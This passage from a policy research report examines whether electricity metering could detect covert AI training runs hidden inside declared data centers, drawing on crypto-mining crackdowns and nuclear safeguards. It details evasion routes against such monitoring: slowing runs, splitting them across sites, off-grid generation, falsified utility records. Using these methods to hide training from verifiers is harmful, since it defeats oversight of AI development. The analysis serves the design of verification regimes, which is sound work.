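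There are two arguments for this method. Adding fake activity can't reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that training needs, so a disguised job should still cross a threshold. A developer also needs to finish the model before it is out of date. Seferis and Fist assume that no one would accept a run longer than 18 months, and count the method as successful if it forces a run to take three years or more.

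Seferis and Fist developed the method with a limit of 10^26 FLOP in mind, and they suggest marking any job above 10^24. They accept extra false alarms in order to miss fewer violations, because they assume that only a handful of companies are involved. That assumption is reasonable at 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size over three years needs about 10^18 FLOP per second, or around 2,600 H100-equivalents at the rate used above, and relatively few customers rent that many. The assumption is not reasonable at the 10^24 limit in the draft from Scher and colleagues, where the same calculation gives about 26 chips and inspectors would have to look at a very large number of ordinary customers.

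Seferis and Fist identify one way the method could fail. A developer could train a model in parts that exchange almost no data, for example by training separate sections independently and merging them at the end. When the paper was written, researchers had tried this only well below the scale of the largest models. If it worked at full scale, the training would appear in the records as unrelated jobs, and Seferis and Fist think verification might then need security features in the chips themselves.

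The method also depends on honest providers, which is a bigger problem for an international agreement than for domestic regulation. In a diversion, the company that keeps the records may be the one breaking the rules, perhaps on its government's orders. It could leave the secret job out of the logs or enter it under an invented customer. If it left the job out, a facility meter might help, because the building would draw more power than the recorded jobs required. If it invented a customer, the power would match the records, and the verifier would have to check whether the customer and its work were real.

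## What is the smallest diversion that grid data can resolve?

The IEA estimates that the world's data centers used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, and Gartner (2026), a market research company, estimates 447 TWh. Spread evenly over the year, the 38 TWh difference is a constant load of 4.3 GW, enough to power ten 90-day training runs of 10^27 FLOP at once.

Differing definitions probably account for some of the gap. An analyst has to decide, for example, whether a server room in an office building or a cryptocurrency mine counts as a data center. Smith and colleagues leave mines out of their US figures. The rest is error, and it is hard to say how much, because nobody has metered the whole industry. The IEA describes even current consumption as uncertain.

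Estimates for single countries can be further apart. For the United States in 2025, Smith and colleagues model about 234 TWh, while S&P Global gives nearly 313 TWh. *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026) reports estimates from the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, of 256 TWh for the United States and 74.4 TWh for China. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* gives a range of roughly 100 to 200 TWh for China in 2025. The top of that range is 126 TWh above the think tank's figure for China, while a 10^27 FLOP training run would add only 0.9 TWh.

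These disagreements can persist for years. *Building accurate energy use statistics for data centers* (2026) reports that published estimates of global data-center consumption in 2020 range from 196 to 1,200 TWh, and attributes the spread to indirect assumptions and highly aggregated statistics.

Analysts agree more closely about growth. The IEA's 17% growth figure for 2025 is about 70 TWh, and Gartner's 15.5% is about 60 TWh. If an analyst leaves out the same facilities every year, subtracting one year's total from the next removes much of the error. But the remaining 10 TWh difference is equivalent to 1.2 GW of constant load.

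### How Berkeley Lab estimates the US total

Smith and colleagues start with the number of servers that manufacturers ship to the United States each year, using data from the market research firm IDC. They assume a service life for each type of server to get the number running in any year. They then estimate each type's average power from its utilization (its average level of activity), using the same straight line between idle and busy power as in the previous section. They multiply this power by the number of servers and add storage and networking equipment to get the electricity used for computing. Finally, they scale up the result to include cooling and power losses, which came to 31% of the US total in 2024.

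Every step adds uncertainty, starting with the count of chips shipped. Analysts who track AI chips estimate sales revenue and convert it to a number of chips using modeled prices. Custom chips, such as Google's TPUs, are especially hard to count because the companies that design them rarely say how many they install. These chips made up 27% of the seven million AI chips shipped in 2024. IDC assigns the world's entire supply of custom chips to the United States, although Google also rents out TPUs in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

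Figures for past years can change too. The revised estimate for 2024 was at the low end of the previous edition's range, mainly because IDC had lowered its count of chips shipped in 2023 and 2024 and experts had given new advice about inference servers. A verifier using the earlier edition as a baseline might have mistaken the revision for a real drop in load.

Smith and colleagues varied one assumption at a time to see how much each changed the 2030 total. The last column converts that change to constant load.

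| Assumption for 2030 | US data-center use | Change in average load |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 649 TWh | none |
| 15% fewer AI chips installed | 578 TWh | −8.1 GW |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −6.7 GW |
| 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh | +1.7 GW |
| Inference servers busier, and AI servers use more power when idle | 782 TWh | +15.2 GW |
| All low values together | 521 TWh | −14.6 GW |
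| All high values together | 843 TWh | +22.1 GW |

The full range is 9.5 to 15.3% of forecast US electricity use in 2030. Smith and colleagues call it a stress test, since the assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so it isn't a confidence interval. The most relevant row here, on inference servers, raises utilization from 20% to 30% and idle power from 20% to 30% of rated power. Together, these changes increase demand by 15 GW without adding any servers. A diversion onto idle chips would also raise utilization without adding servers, so in this kind of model it would look like a slightly wrong assumption about utilization.

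### How far forecasts have moved

A verifier can't reliably avoid these problems by treating data-center electricity use above a forecast as suspicious, because recent forecasts have been too unstable. In November 2025, Gartner (2025) projected that data centers worldwide would use 980 TWh in 2030. By June 2026 it had raised that projection to over 1,200 TWh, although its estimate for 2025 had barely changed.

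The research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) has revised its US forecast even more. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that BNEF's forecast of demand in 2035 rose from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW that December and 194 GW in July 2026, about two and a half times the April 2025 figure.

BNEF's near-term forecast was also too low. According to Utility Dive, a trade publication, the firm found that installed US capacity at the end of 2025 was over 47 GW, 16% more than it had forecast. The error was roughly 6.5 GW of capacity, so the error in actual consumption would be smaller. BNEF now publishes two outlooks, one based on known construction projects and the other on expected chip deliveries, and they differ by 42 GW in 2030. Forecasts that use similar methods can also disagree. Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with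 their own, yet the IEA's 2025 projection for the United States in 2030 was about 430 TWh, a third below theirs.

### A rule for detection

To decide whether a diversion would stand out, the verifier needs to know how much the measured load usually differs from the expected load when nobody is cheating. This difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of σ. If it follows a normal distribution, an alarm that goes off when the measured load exceeds the expected load by more than 2.33σ has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

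Now suppose that a secret run adds a load D. The difference varies around D instead of zero. For it to exceed the alarm level 95% of the time, D has to be 1.64σ above that level. The smallest diversion that the verifier can reliably detect is therefore

D = (2.33 + 1.64) × σ ≈ 4σ.

The rule applies to load that the run adds. As the previous section showed, a run that displaces declared work may add almost no load, and a small σ then helps little.

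Diversions smaller than 4σ can still be detected. A diversion of 2σ sets off the alarm about 37% of the time, which might be enough to worry an operator who would suffer badly if caught. A verifier can also lower the alarm threshold to catch more of these diversions, if it accepts more false alarms. But the test provides very little information about diversions below about 1σ.

If σ is a fixed percentage of the total, the smallest detectable diversion grows with the industry. The table uses the IEA's figures for the world and Smith and colleagues' figures for the United States. A 90-day training run of 10^27 FLOP draws 0.42 GW.

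| Total | Average load | Smallest detectable diversion, 1% error | Smallest detectable diversion, 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 55 GW | 2.2 GW | 11 GW |
| World, 2030 | 108 GW | 4.3 GW | 22 GW |
| United States, 2025 | 27 GW | 1.1 GW | 5.3 GW |
| United States, 2030 | 74 GW | 3.0 GW | 15 GW |

An estimate with a 1% error would be far more accurate than any published estimate, but every training run at the proposed limits would still be too small to detect. By 2030, seven 10^27 FLOP runs could take place at once in US data centers and together stay below the 1% threshold.

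### What averaging can and can't fix

Collecting more readings reduces some errors. Suppose a verifier's prediction for a 500 MW campus has a standard error of 25 MW in any one hour. If the hourly errors were independent, averaging over the 2,160 hours of a 90-day run would divide the standard error by √2,160, or about 46, leaving about 0.5 MW. A diversion of little more than 2 MW would then be detectable.

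Real errors last longer than an hour. A busy week for customers raises the load on every day of that week, and a heat wave raises cooling demand for as long as it lasts. If each error persists for about a week, 90 days contain only 13 independent readings. The average is then off by 7 MW, and the smallest detectable diversion rises to 28 MW.

Collecting more data doesn't reduce a bias that lasts for the whole period. If the verifier has underestimated the idle power of a chip, every reading is wrong in the same direction, and a year of data corrects the error no better than a day of it does. Similarly, ten analysts who use the same shipment data may produce estimates that agree closely but are all wrong.

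A verifier with readings from before the run began can remove a constant bias by looking for changes in load, but growth in demand also changes the load. Growth of 70 TWh a year adds 100 MW of average load every four to five days, or around 2 GW during a 90-day run. To detect a 42 MW run (10^26 FLOP), a verifier would need to predict that growth with a standard error of about 10 MW, or half of one percent of the growth.

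The operator can also train more slowly, which lowers the power of the same run from 125 MW over 30 days to about 10 MW over a year. Suppose the verifier's average for the campus has a persistent error of 25 MW. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the verifier would almost certainly detect the 30-day run, but the chance of detection falls to about 26% if the run takes 90 days and 3% if it takes a year. Training slowly therefore gives the operator a large advantage, provided the model isn't out of date when it is finished.

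### From the nation to the single site

Measuring closer to the data center removes other customers' electricity use from the reading. How much this helps depends on what the verifier still has to predict.

National totals for data-center electricity use are annual estimates from models. If their error is 5%, which is optimistic given the gap between the estimates of 234 and 313 TWh, the smallest detectable diversion in the United States is 5.3 GW. Total US electricity consumption is measured much more accurately because utilities meter almost every customer, but it is more than 20 times what data centers used in 2024. An error of only 0.5% in that total would be about 2.3 GW, which would make the smallest detectable diversion 9 GW. The verifier would also have to predict how much electricity every home and factory in the country should use.

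Grid operators measure a whole region's load at least hourly, which gives a verifier many more readings, but these combine data centers with all other demand. Suppose a region's load averages 50 GW and the verifier can predict it with a standard error of 2%, or 1 GW. The smallest detectable diversion is then 4 GW, four times the standard error. Estimates of the data-center share alone are no better. BNEF forecast 7.4 GW of data-center capacity on the main Texas grid for the end of 2025 and now estimates that the actual figure was 8.9 GW. That 1.5 GW error is more than three times the power of a 10^27 FLOP training run.

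A substation steps down the voltage for a small area, and utilities can usually read its load every few seconds or minutes. Suppose one substation supplies the 500 MW campus and a town that uses 100 MW. If the verifier can predict each of them to within 5%, the errors are 25 MW for the campus and 5 MW for the town. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(25² + 5²) ≈ 25.5 MW.

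The smallest detectable diversion is about 102 MW. Removing the town from the reading lowers it only to 100 MW, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the campus.

A better meter at the campus would make little difference, because most of the error comes from predicting what the campus should draw. Meters for billing large customers are typically accurate to about 0.5% or better. On a 500 MW load, a standard error of 0.5% is 2.5 MW, so a verifier who knew exactly what the campus should draw could detect a 10 MW diversion. Adding a 5% prediction error raises the combined error to 25.1 MW, and a perfect meter would reduce it only to 25 MW.

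| Level | Load in the example | Main source of error | Standard error | Smallest detectable diversion | Size of a 90-day run at that power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation, data centers only | 27 GW | Modeled total | 1.3 GW | 5.3 GW | 1.3×10^28 FLOP |
| Grid region, all customers | 50 GW | Prediction of regional load | 1 GW | 4 GW | 9.6×10^27 FLOP |
| Substation | 600 MW | Prediction of campus load | 25.5 MW | 102 MW | 2.4×10^26 FLOP |
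| Single site | 500 MW | Prediction of campus load | 25 MW | 100 MW | 2.4×10^26 FLOP |
| Single site, perfect prediction | 500 MW | Meter | 2.5 MW | 10 MW | 2.4×10^25 FLOP |

The percentages for regions, substations and sites are illustrative, and a 5% error for a site may be too low. The inference campus in the previous section drew 180 MW under Smith and colleagues' central assumptions for 2030. Under their higher assumptions (30% for both utilization and idle power), it would draw 255 MW. A verifier with a complete and honest list of the equipment could therefore be wrong about the campus's demand by 75 MW, more than a 50 MW secret run would draw.

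Cooling also affects the prediction. Smith and colleagues estimate that facilities serving AI equipment used 1.145 units of electricity in 2024 for every unit that reached the computing equipment. On a campus drawing 500 MW, that overhead is about 63 MW. If hot weather raised the overhead by a fifth, the campus would draw about 13 MW more. The verifier could correct for much of this with temperature records. Correcting for customer demand is harder, because the verifier would have to rely on the operator to report what customers asked for.

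If the verifier could somehow predict the campus load to within 1%, that error and the 0.5% meter error would combine to 5.6 MW, and the smallest detectable diversion would be 22 MW. Over 90 days, that much power could support a training run of about 5×10^25 FLOP, 50 times the limit in the draft agreement from Scher and colleagues. A run at that limit would draw 0.42 MW over the same period, less than 0.1% of the campus load and well within the meter's error.

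### False alarms from many sites

Testing every declared facility would produce more false alarms than testing one. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity. If a verifier tested each of them once a month with a 1% false-alarm rate, it would get five false alarms a month on average, or 60 a year. If one of the 500 were cheating, with a diversion just large enough for a 95% chance of detection, only about one in six alarms that month would be real.

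The verifier could investigate all of them. Sixty inspections a year is manageable, and inspectors might want to visit most of these sites anyway. But if the verifier tested every site each hour, it would get almost 44,000 false alarms a year.

Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but lets larger diversions go undetected. To expect only one false alarm a year from 6,000 monthly tests, the verifier would have to set the false-alarm rate at 1 in 6,000. That would raise the alarm level from 2.33σ to about 3.6σ, and the smallest detectable diversion from 4σ to 5.2σ. With daily tests, the smallest detectable diversion would be about 6σ. For the campus with a 25 MW error, these limits are 100 MW for a single test, 130 MW with monthly tests and 150 MW with daily tests.

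These figures assume that errors follow a normal distribution, which is probably too optimistic. An operator might switch on a new hall of servers, sign a large customer or lose part of the site to a fault. Any of these could change the load by far more than a normal distribution would predict, so the real number of false alarms would be higher.

Adding up the readings from several sites helps only if their errors are independent. Ten 500 MW campuses with independent errors of 25 MW each have a combined error of 79 MW, and the smallest detectable diversion across all ten is 316 MW. If the verifier makes the same mistake at every site, such as using the wrong idle power for a common chip, the errors add up to 250 MW and the smallest detectable diversion rises to 1,000 MW. In both cases, an operator can hide more power by splitting a run among the ten sites than by using one.

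### Power that never crosses the grid

All of these calculations assume that the electricity comes through the grid, but a growing number of data centers plan to generate their own. The IEA expects around 15 to 27 GW of on-site natural gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, where developers are tired of waiting for grid connections. Using satellite tracking, it found that about one-fifth of the US projects had started clearing land or building.

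In the earlier case, a secret run on idle chips raises a campus's load from 460 to 500 MW. If the operator supplies the extra 40 MW from on-site gas turbines, the grid connection still carries 460 MW, and utility records show no change.

Such a campus might well have spare turbines. The IEA calculates that a data center relying on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and changes in load. For a 500 MW campus, that is 150 to 350 MW of extra capacity. The number of turbines at a site is therefore weak evidence of how much power it uses.

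Koopmanschap and Barten consider it relatively easy to evade power monitoring at any scale by generating electricity off the grid. They warn that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generation could make off-grid generation look normal. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to build a substantial covert power supply.

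At a declared facility, the obvious remedy is to meter the generators as well as the grid connection, but the verifier would also have to be confident that there were no other generators. Fuel deliveries offer a partial check. Supplying 40 MW for 90 days from diesel generators would take roughly 23 million liters of fuel. That is eight or nine large tanker trucks a day, which satellites or cameras at the gate could spot. Gas arrives by pipeline, so the verifier would have to meter the pipeline and estimate how efficiently the turbines turn gas into electricity.

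### Size limits for hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a data center can be before power monitoring stops being useful for finding undeclared sites with high, steady loads. They consider three sizes, assuming about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW. Utilities would notice a load of that size, but many other customers draw as much, so someone would still have to find out which of them was running AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China and many that companies run for themselves. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals can have steady loads as well.

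A search for a site drawing 1 MW would have to cover between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, along with hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. A 100 kW site would fit in a 12-meter shipping container and blend in with the millions of ordinary commercial customers in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an outside observer could not distinguish it by its power use.

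One recommendation is to combine power records with satellite and aerial images, because a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of electricity. This wouldn't help at a declared campus.

The 10 MW figure for hidden sites also doesn't apply to diversion. A hidden 10 MW site appears in a utility's records as a new customer, but a 10 MW diversion at a 500 MW campus is only 2% of the load, which would be too small to detect with a 5% prediction error. An operator with a large declared campus could therefore hide a 10 MW run there more easily than in a new building, at least from someone who had only electricity data.

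### The same problem with plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have faced a version of this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not secretly taking material from civilian plants to make weapons. One of its main methods is material accounting, which compares the amount of plutonium that should be in a plant with the amount inspectors measure. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing.

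Accurate measurements can reveal the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium at a small plant, but at a large plant even a small percentage error can be many times that amount. Japan's Rokkasho plant, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, is designed to process about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's standard figure for measurement error at plants of this type is 1%, which at Rokkasho is 80 kilograms a year. Under the 4σ rule, an annual balance there could reliably detect only losses of at least 320 kilograms, 40 times the amount of concern.

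Inspectors responded partly by calculating the balance more often. In one month, the plant would process about 670 kilograms, so a 1% error would be under 7 kilograms and the smallest detectable loss would be about 27 kilograms. This makes a large, sudden diversion much easier to detect, but someone who takes a little each month can still stay below the threshold. A bias in the instruments would also carry over from one balance to the next.

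For that reason, the IAEA supplements accounting at large plants with cameras, seals, instruments that continuously track the liquid in tanks, and inspectors who are present while the plant is running. It also checks the building against its declared design to look for hidden pipes or rooms. Baker and colleagues propose adapting these design checks to data centers to make sure that an operator hasn't built a concealed room for undeclared chips. They also suggest cameras to show whether anyone has removed or tampered with chips or the verifier's equipment.

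These measures would carry over well to detecting undeclared chips, but less well to detecting diversion. Plutonium has to leave its authorized location before anyone can put it in a weapon, so a camera or seal can reveal the theft even when the accounts can't. An operator can divert chips to a secret training run without removing them from their racks or breaking a seal.

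## Has electricity data found hidden computing before?

Cryptocurrency mining is the closest real case of computing hidden in ordinary electricity demand. Miners run computers that guess at solutions to a puzzle, and the first to find one earns new coins. Electricity is their main running cost, so they have a reason to steal it, and in countries that ban mining they also have a reason to hide. Utilities have caught thousands of miners stealing power. But Chinese investigators who found mining inside public institutions started from internet traffic. Another mine, which used a tenth of a city's electricity, seems to have been exposed partly because of a lawsuit.

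### Mining in China after the 2021 ban

China had more bitcoin mining than any other country until its government banned it in 2021. Estimates of what happened next come from mining pools, which combine many miners' work, split the rewards, and can see the internet protocol (IP) address each miner connects from. In *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used records from four pools to estimate that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.29% in September. In January 2022 it was 21.11%, second only to the United States.

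Miners could hardly have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely that many of them kept mining all summer behind foreign proxy servers, which make a connection appear to come from another country. Proxies may also explain Germany's 3.06% share, since the researchers knew of no significant mining there. An estimate of zero is therefore least reliable just after a ban, when miners have the most reason to hide.

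Mining in China has continued since then. According to a Reuters article carried by GulfBase (2025), China had 14% of the world's bitcoin mining at the end of October 2025, and miners were taking advantage of cheap electricity and a data-center boom in some provinces. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (U.S. Energy Information Administration, 2024) gives a Cambridge estimate that bitcoin mining drew 19 GW worldwide in January 2024. Fourteen percent of that is about 2.7 GW, or more than six times the load of a 90-day training run of 10^27 FLOP. This figure is very rough, because the range for the world total was 9.1 to 44 GW.

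The 14% figure also comes from mining data rather than electricity records, and it is not broken down by province. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) relies on suppliers of mining machines for its claim that much of the activity is in Xinjiang. It is unknown how much of the load is new, stolen or diverted.

Chinese officials used electricity data to search for cryptocurrency mines. Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”*, from early 2022, reports that power authorities watched for abnormal consumption, while telecom authorities checked network traffic and banks looked for unusual flows of money. It also reports that Inner Mongolia closed 45 mining projects in the first nine months of 2021, which was expected to save 6.58 TWh a year. That is an average of 750 MW, or about 17 MW per project. Many large mines had operated openly before the ban, so these were probably not hard to find.

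Officials in Yunnan province stopped small hydropower stations from illegally supplying cryptocurrency miners. They expected this to save 2 TWh a year, an average of about 230 MW. The national rules against mining specifically forbid power plants from supplying miners directly, before the electricity reaches the grid. A grid operator would see such a plant delivering less power than it should, but would not see a new customer.

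Smaller miners adapted to the search for abnormal consumption. According to The Block's *China's escalated crypto mining crackdown* (2021), some ran their machines for only part of the week and others found power elsewhere. One miner described making deals with factories that already used a lot of electricity, so that a medium-sized mine would not stand out. This is close to diversion because the mine is inside legitimate premises where high demand is expected, but it still adds to the factory's total consumption. The miner said the arrangement depended on personal trust because someone might report it. The Block doesn't report how many mines the utility found from abnormal consumption, so we can't judge the search's success rate.

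### Mining inside public institutions

The cases most like diversion come from the wealthy eastern provinces of Jiangsu and Zhejiang, where people were mining in universities, government offices and state-owned companies. Some mined with graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that includes the H100. At the time, miners could use GPUs to earn ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Ethereum has since switched to a method that needs very little computing.

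Jiangsu's communications regulator measured 136.77 megabits per second of traffic from the province to mining pools, Forkast reported. It traced this traffic to 4,502 IP addresses, about a fifth of them in public institutions. Together, the miners used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 11 MW. *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (Fortune, 2021) puts that at 0.01% of the province's electricity demand.

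Nobody could have detected a load that made up 0.01% of a provincial total. The load averaged only 2.4 kilowatts per address, about as much as a couple of electric heaters, and far below the 100 kilowatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten think a site blends in with ordinary commercial customers. Investigators could, however, trace an IP address to a building and an electricity account.

Zhejiang used the same approach. Its investigators screened 4,699 IP addresses and linked 184 of them to 77 public bodies, according to *China's Zhejiang Busts GPU Mining Operation in Public Facilities* (CoinDesk, 2021). Inspectors then raided 20 institutions and found that 14 were mining deliberately. Forkast's final count was 34 institutions that mined deliberately and 32 whose computers mined because of malware. The authorities seized 68 machines and penalized 48 people.

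In the deliberate cases, the machines ran on legitimate premises and the institution presumably paid for their electricity, but some of them were new, so total consumption would have gone up. The malware cases are closer to a diverted training run, because the institution's existing computers were doing work it had not approved, apparently often without its knowledge. Renmin University of China's *“挖矿”排查处置方法* (2021), a guide to finding and removing such malware, tells staff to look for processors running above 90% and for large numbers of outgoing connections in the logs. Both checks require access to the computer or its network, and neither uses an electricity meter.

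In September 2021, inspectors in several Chinese provinces also visited colleges, research institutions and data centers to look for cryptocurrency miners posing as data researchers or storage businesses, according to Bloomberg's *China Intensifies Hunt for Cryptocurrency Miners in Hiding*. The following year, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2022) ordered data-center operators to check their own sites and customers and to sign a pledge not to mine. It threatened operators who broke the pledge with higher electricity prices. The commission also promised continuous monitoring, but its notice did not specify what officials would monitor.

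### The "supercomputing" center in Fuzhou

The closest precedent for a state-backed violation is from Fuzhou, in Jiangxi province. From 2017 to 2020, a company there ran about 160,000 cryptocurrency-mining machines and used about 10% of the city's electricity, according to *Official confesses to 'blindly promote virtual currency mining' in anti-graft documentary* (Yang, 2023). The reports give no megawatt figure, but if each machine drew about a kilowatt, the load was around 160 MW. H100s drawing that much power for 90 days could do a training run of nearly 4×10^26 FLOP.

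Xiao Yi, the city's Communist Party chief, promoted the company as a "big data" and cloud-computing business. After the central government turned against mining in 2018, he had city departments make up statistics and reclassify the company's electricity use. He also told the company to put on a show for visiting officials, according to *Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession* (Shen, 2023). In August 2023, a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power.

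The company's load was new, and its stated purpose was false. The meters worked, and someone at the utility must have known that one customer was using a tenth of the city's power. More accurate readings would not have helped, because the people responsible for the records were helping to hide what the power was for. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, which may not be available when a government is cheating.

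Electricity data doesn't seem to have exposed the mine. In *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021), The Block traces the case to a quarrel with Genesis Mining, the mine's foreign equipment supplier. In 2018 the Fuzhou company began keeping the coins for itself. Genesis Mining sued for the return of 560,000 GPUs and 60,580 bitcoin machines, met resistance from the local government, and took the matter to the German embassy. By the time the case reached China's supreme court, senior officials were paying attention to what the "supercomputing" center really did. The account relies partly on unnamed sources, and the link between the lawsuit and Xiao's arrest is a plausible inference.

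### Stolen electricity in Malaysia

Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises that had illegally used electricity for cryptocurrency mining between 2020 and August 2025. It put its losses at RM4.57 billion, or about $1.1 billion (Eng, 2025, *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*), which is around $80,000 per site. As reported in the press, the ministry's reply to parliament gave no figure in megawatts. At an assumed price of RM0.50 per kilowatt-hour, the losses would equal about 9 TWh, or an average load of 180 MW across the country for the whole period.

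This is by far the largest number of detections in any of these cases, and the electricity was stolen. *TNB loses RM4.6b to crypto theft* explains that Malaysia has no specific law on mining, and that the offense is tampering with a meter or bypassing it. The utility has built a database of suspected premises and their owners and tenants, and is installing smart meters that can reveal tampering. It is also testing the use of meters on distribution transformers, which each supply a group of nearby customers.

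A transformer meter helps detect theft because the electricity leaving the transformer should match the total on the customers' meters, apart from small losses in the wires. A larger gap probably means someone is stealing. The utility doesn't have to know what any customer is doing or predict how much each one should use. The same check would miss a diverted training run, because the data center's meter would record all of the electricity, the operator would pay for it, and the two totals would match.

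The Malaysian figures also lack a denominator, because they include only the sites that the utility found and omit both the sites it missed and the honest customers it investigated. They combine detections made from meter data with those that began with a tip or a raid.

### Counting legal mines in the United States

American miners were hard to count even though they mostly had no reason to hide. The count of 137 US mines in the previous section comes from the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA), which compiles official US energy statistics. By early 2024, the agency had found a maximum power draw for only 101 of them, so the 10,275 MW total, an average of about 100 MW per mine, leaves out the other 36. It had both a location and a capacity for just 52.

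The agency built this list from trade publications, news articles, companies' financial reports, internet searches and mining companies' replies to questions from members of Congress, not from electricity records. It said the job was difficult because mines are scattered among millions of electricity customers and move around in search of cheaper power. Truthout adds that private contracts with utilities often conceal how much electricity larger mines use.

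The local utility certainly knew about a 100 MW customer, but nobody had to tell the national statistics agency that the customer was a cryptocurrency mine. Its load was therefore visible but not identified as computing. An agreement that required declarations would solve that problem, but not diversion.

Electricity data did help in one part of the study. The EIA learned from press articles and company reports that miners had set up at five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania. Its records showed that generation at these plants had risen sharply from 2021, and that the plants were using a growing share of their output on site. The change was large because the plants had previously been running well below capacity. The records confirmed the reports, but the EIA had needed those reports to know which plants to check.

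Total consumption remained very uncertain. The EIA estimated that bitcoin mining used 25 to 91 TWh in the United States in 2023, or 0.6% to 2.3% of national demand. The gap between those figures is equivalent to a constant load of 7.5 GW, enough for about 18 training runs of 10^27 FLOP at once. To get better numbers, the agency launched a mandatory monthly survey in 2024, but later discontinued it. In 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better tracking of mines as an option for the federal government.

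### How a state's diversion would differ

A state that diverted its own declared capacity would avoid much of what exposed miners. It would pay its bills, so no utility would have losses to investigate. And if the state controlled the utility, it could change the records, as Xiao did.

Network evidence would also be weaker for AI training than for mining. A mining machine has to keep contacting a pool, so investigators in Jiangsu and Zhejiang could look for connections to known pools. During training, the heavy traffic runs between chips on the data center's internal network. Koopmanschap and Barten think that the traffic leaving the building is modest and intermittent, and that an operator could disconnect the training network from the outside world. Investigators would then need access to the building to observe the internal network.

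Size is more favorable to the verifier. The 50 MW diversion in the earlier example is more than four times all the mining that Jiangsu reported, and it would be on one campus instead of at 4,500 addresses. A verifier would also have perhaps several hundred declared facilities to watch, while a utility has to search millions of customers. Mining machines run at a nearly constant load, whereas training makes power rise and fall in a pattern that a fast meter might pick up. None of the mining cases tested this, because investigators looked for unusual totals, missing payments or suspicious connections.

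People may be the most useful source of evidence that carries over from these cases to covert AI training. The miner who hid in a factory worried about being reported, and the Fuzhou company was caught at least partly because of a partner it had cheated. A state using its own chips and staff would have no foreign supplier to sue it, but it would still need engineers to set up the training run and keep it going for weeks, and any of them could tell an inspector what the chips were doing.

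## How much hidden computation can an energy meter rule out?

If a verifier had a perfect meter on every chip and a complete list of the declared work, and knew that the chips had done it, most of the uncertainty about how much power a campus should draw would be gone. The verifier still couldn't work out exactly how many operations a chip had performed, because the energy per operation isn't fixed. An operator who did the declared work with less energy than expected could use the difference for undeclared computation. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much computation an operator could hide this way, and measured the quantities in their formula on Nvidia A100s, the generation of chip before the H100.

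### What one operation costs

Their model describes a chip's power with a straight line:

P = r × F + P₀

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy per operation. P₀ is the overhead, the power that goes to things other than computing, such as leakage current and cooling. The slope depends on the job, unlike in the earlier straight-line model of the 500 MW campus.

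Adding up the equation over time shows that total energy equals the number of operations times the average energy per operation, plus the overhead. An energy meter measures only the total. Leaving overhead aside, 100 joules is enough for 50 trillion operations at 2 picojoules (pJ, or trillionths of a joule) each, or 100 trillion at 1 pJ each.

The energy per operation varies because computing uses energy mainly when circuits switch between 0 and 1. The energy per switch depends on how much circuitry has to charge and on the square of the voltage. A faster clock produces more switches per second but also more operations, so speed by itself doesn't change r. However, r does depend on the number format, the data, memory use and voltage.

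The number format has the largest effect. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes far more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit numbers, and on the A100 the energy per operation varied 13.5-fold depending on the format.

Data values affect energy use because a circuit that receives the same bits twice in a row has nothing to switch. With the format and memory use held fixed, Kimpson and colleagues found a 1.88-fold difference between the least and most energy-intensive data. Engineers have known about this effect for years. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), one matrix multiplication drew from about 60% to 100% of a chip's rated power, depending on the input values. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites later tests in which the data changed a chip's power by nearly 40%.

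Fetching numbers from distant memory also uses more energy than fetching them from nearby memory. This made only a 4% difference in the A100 tests, because a large matrix multiplication reuses each number many times. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much bigger difference in work that spends most of its time moving data. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) attributes 17.9% of the energy of one large matrix multiplication on the newer B200 chip to data movement. Rearranging the steps of the same multiplication cut that share to 12.6% and the total energy by more than 5%.

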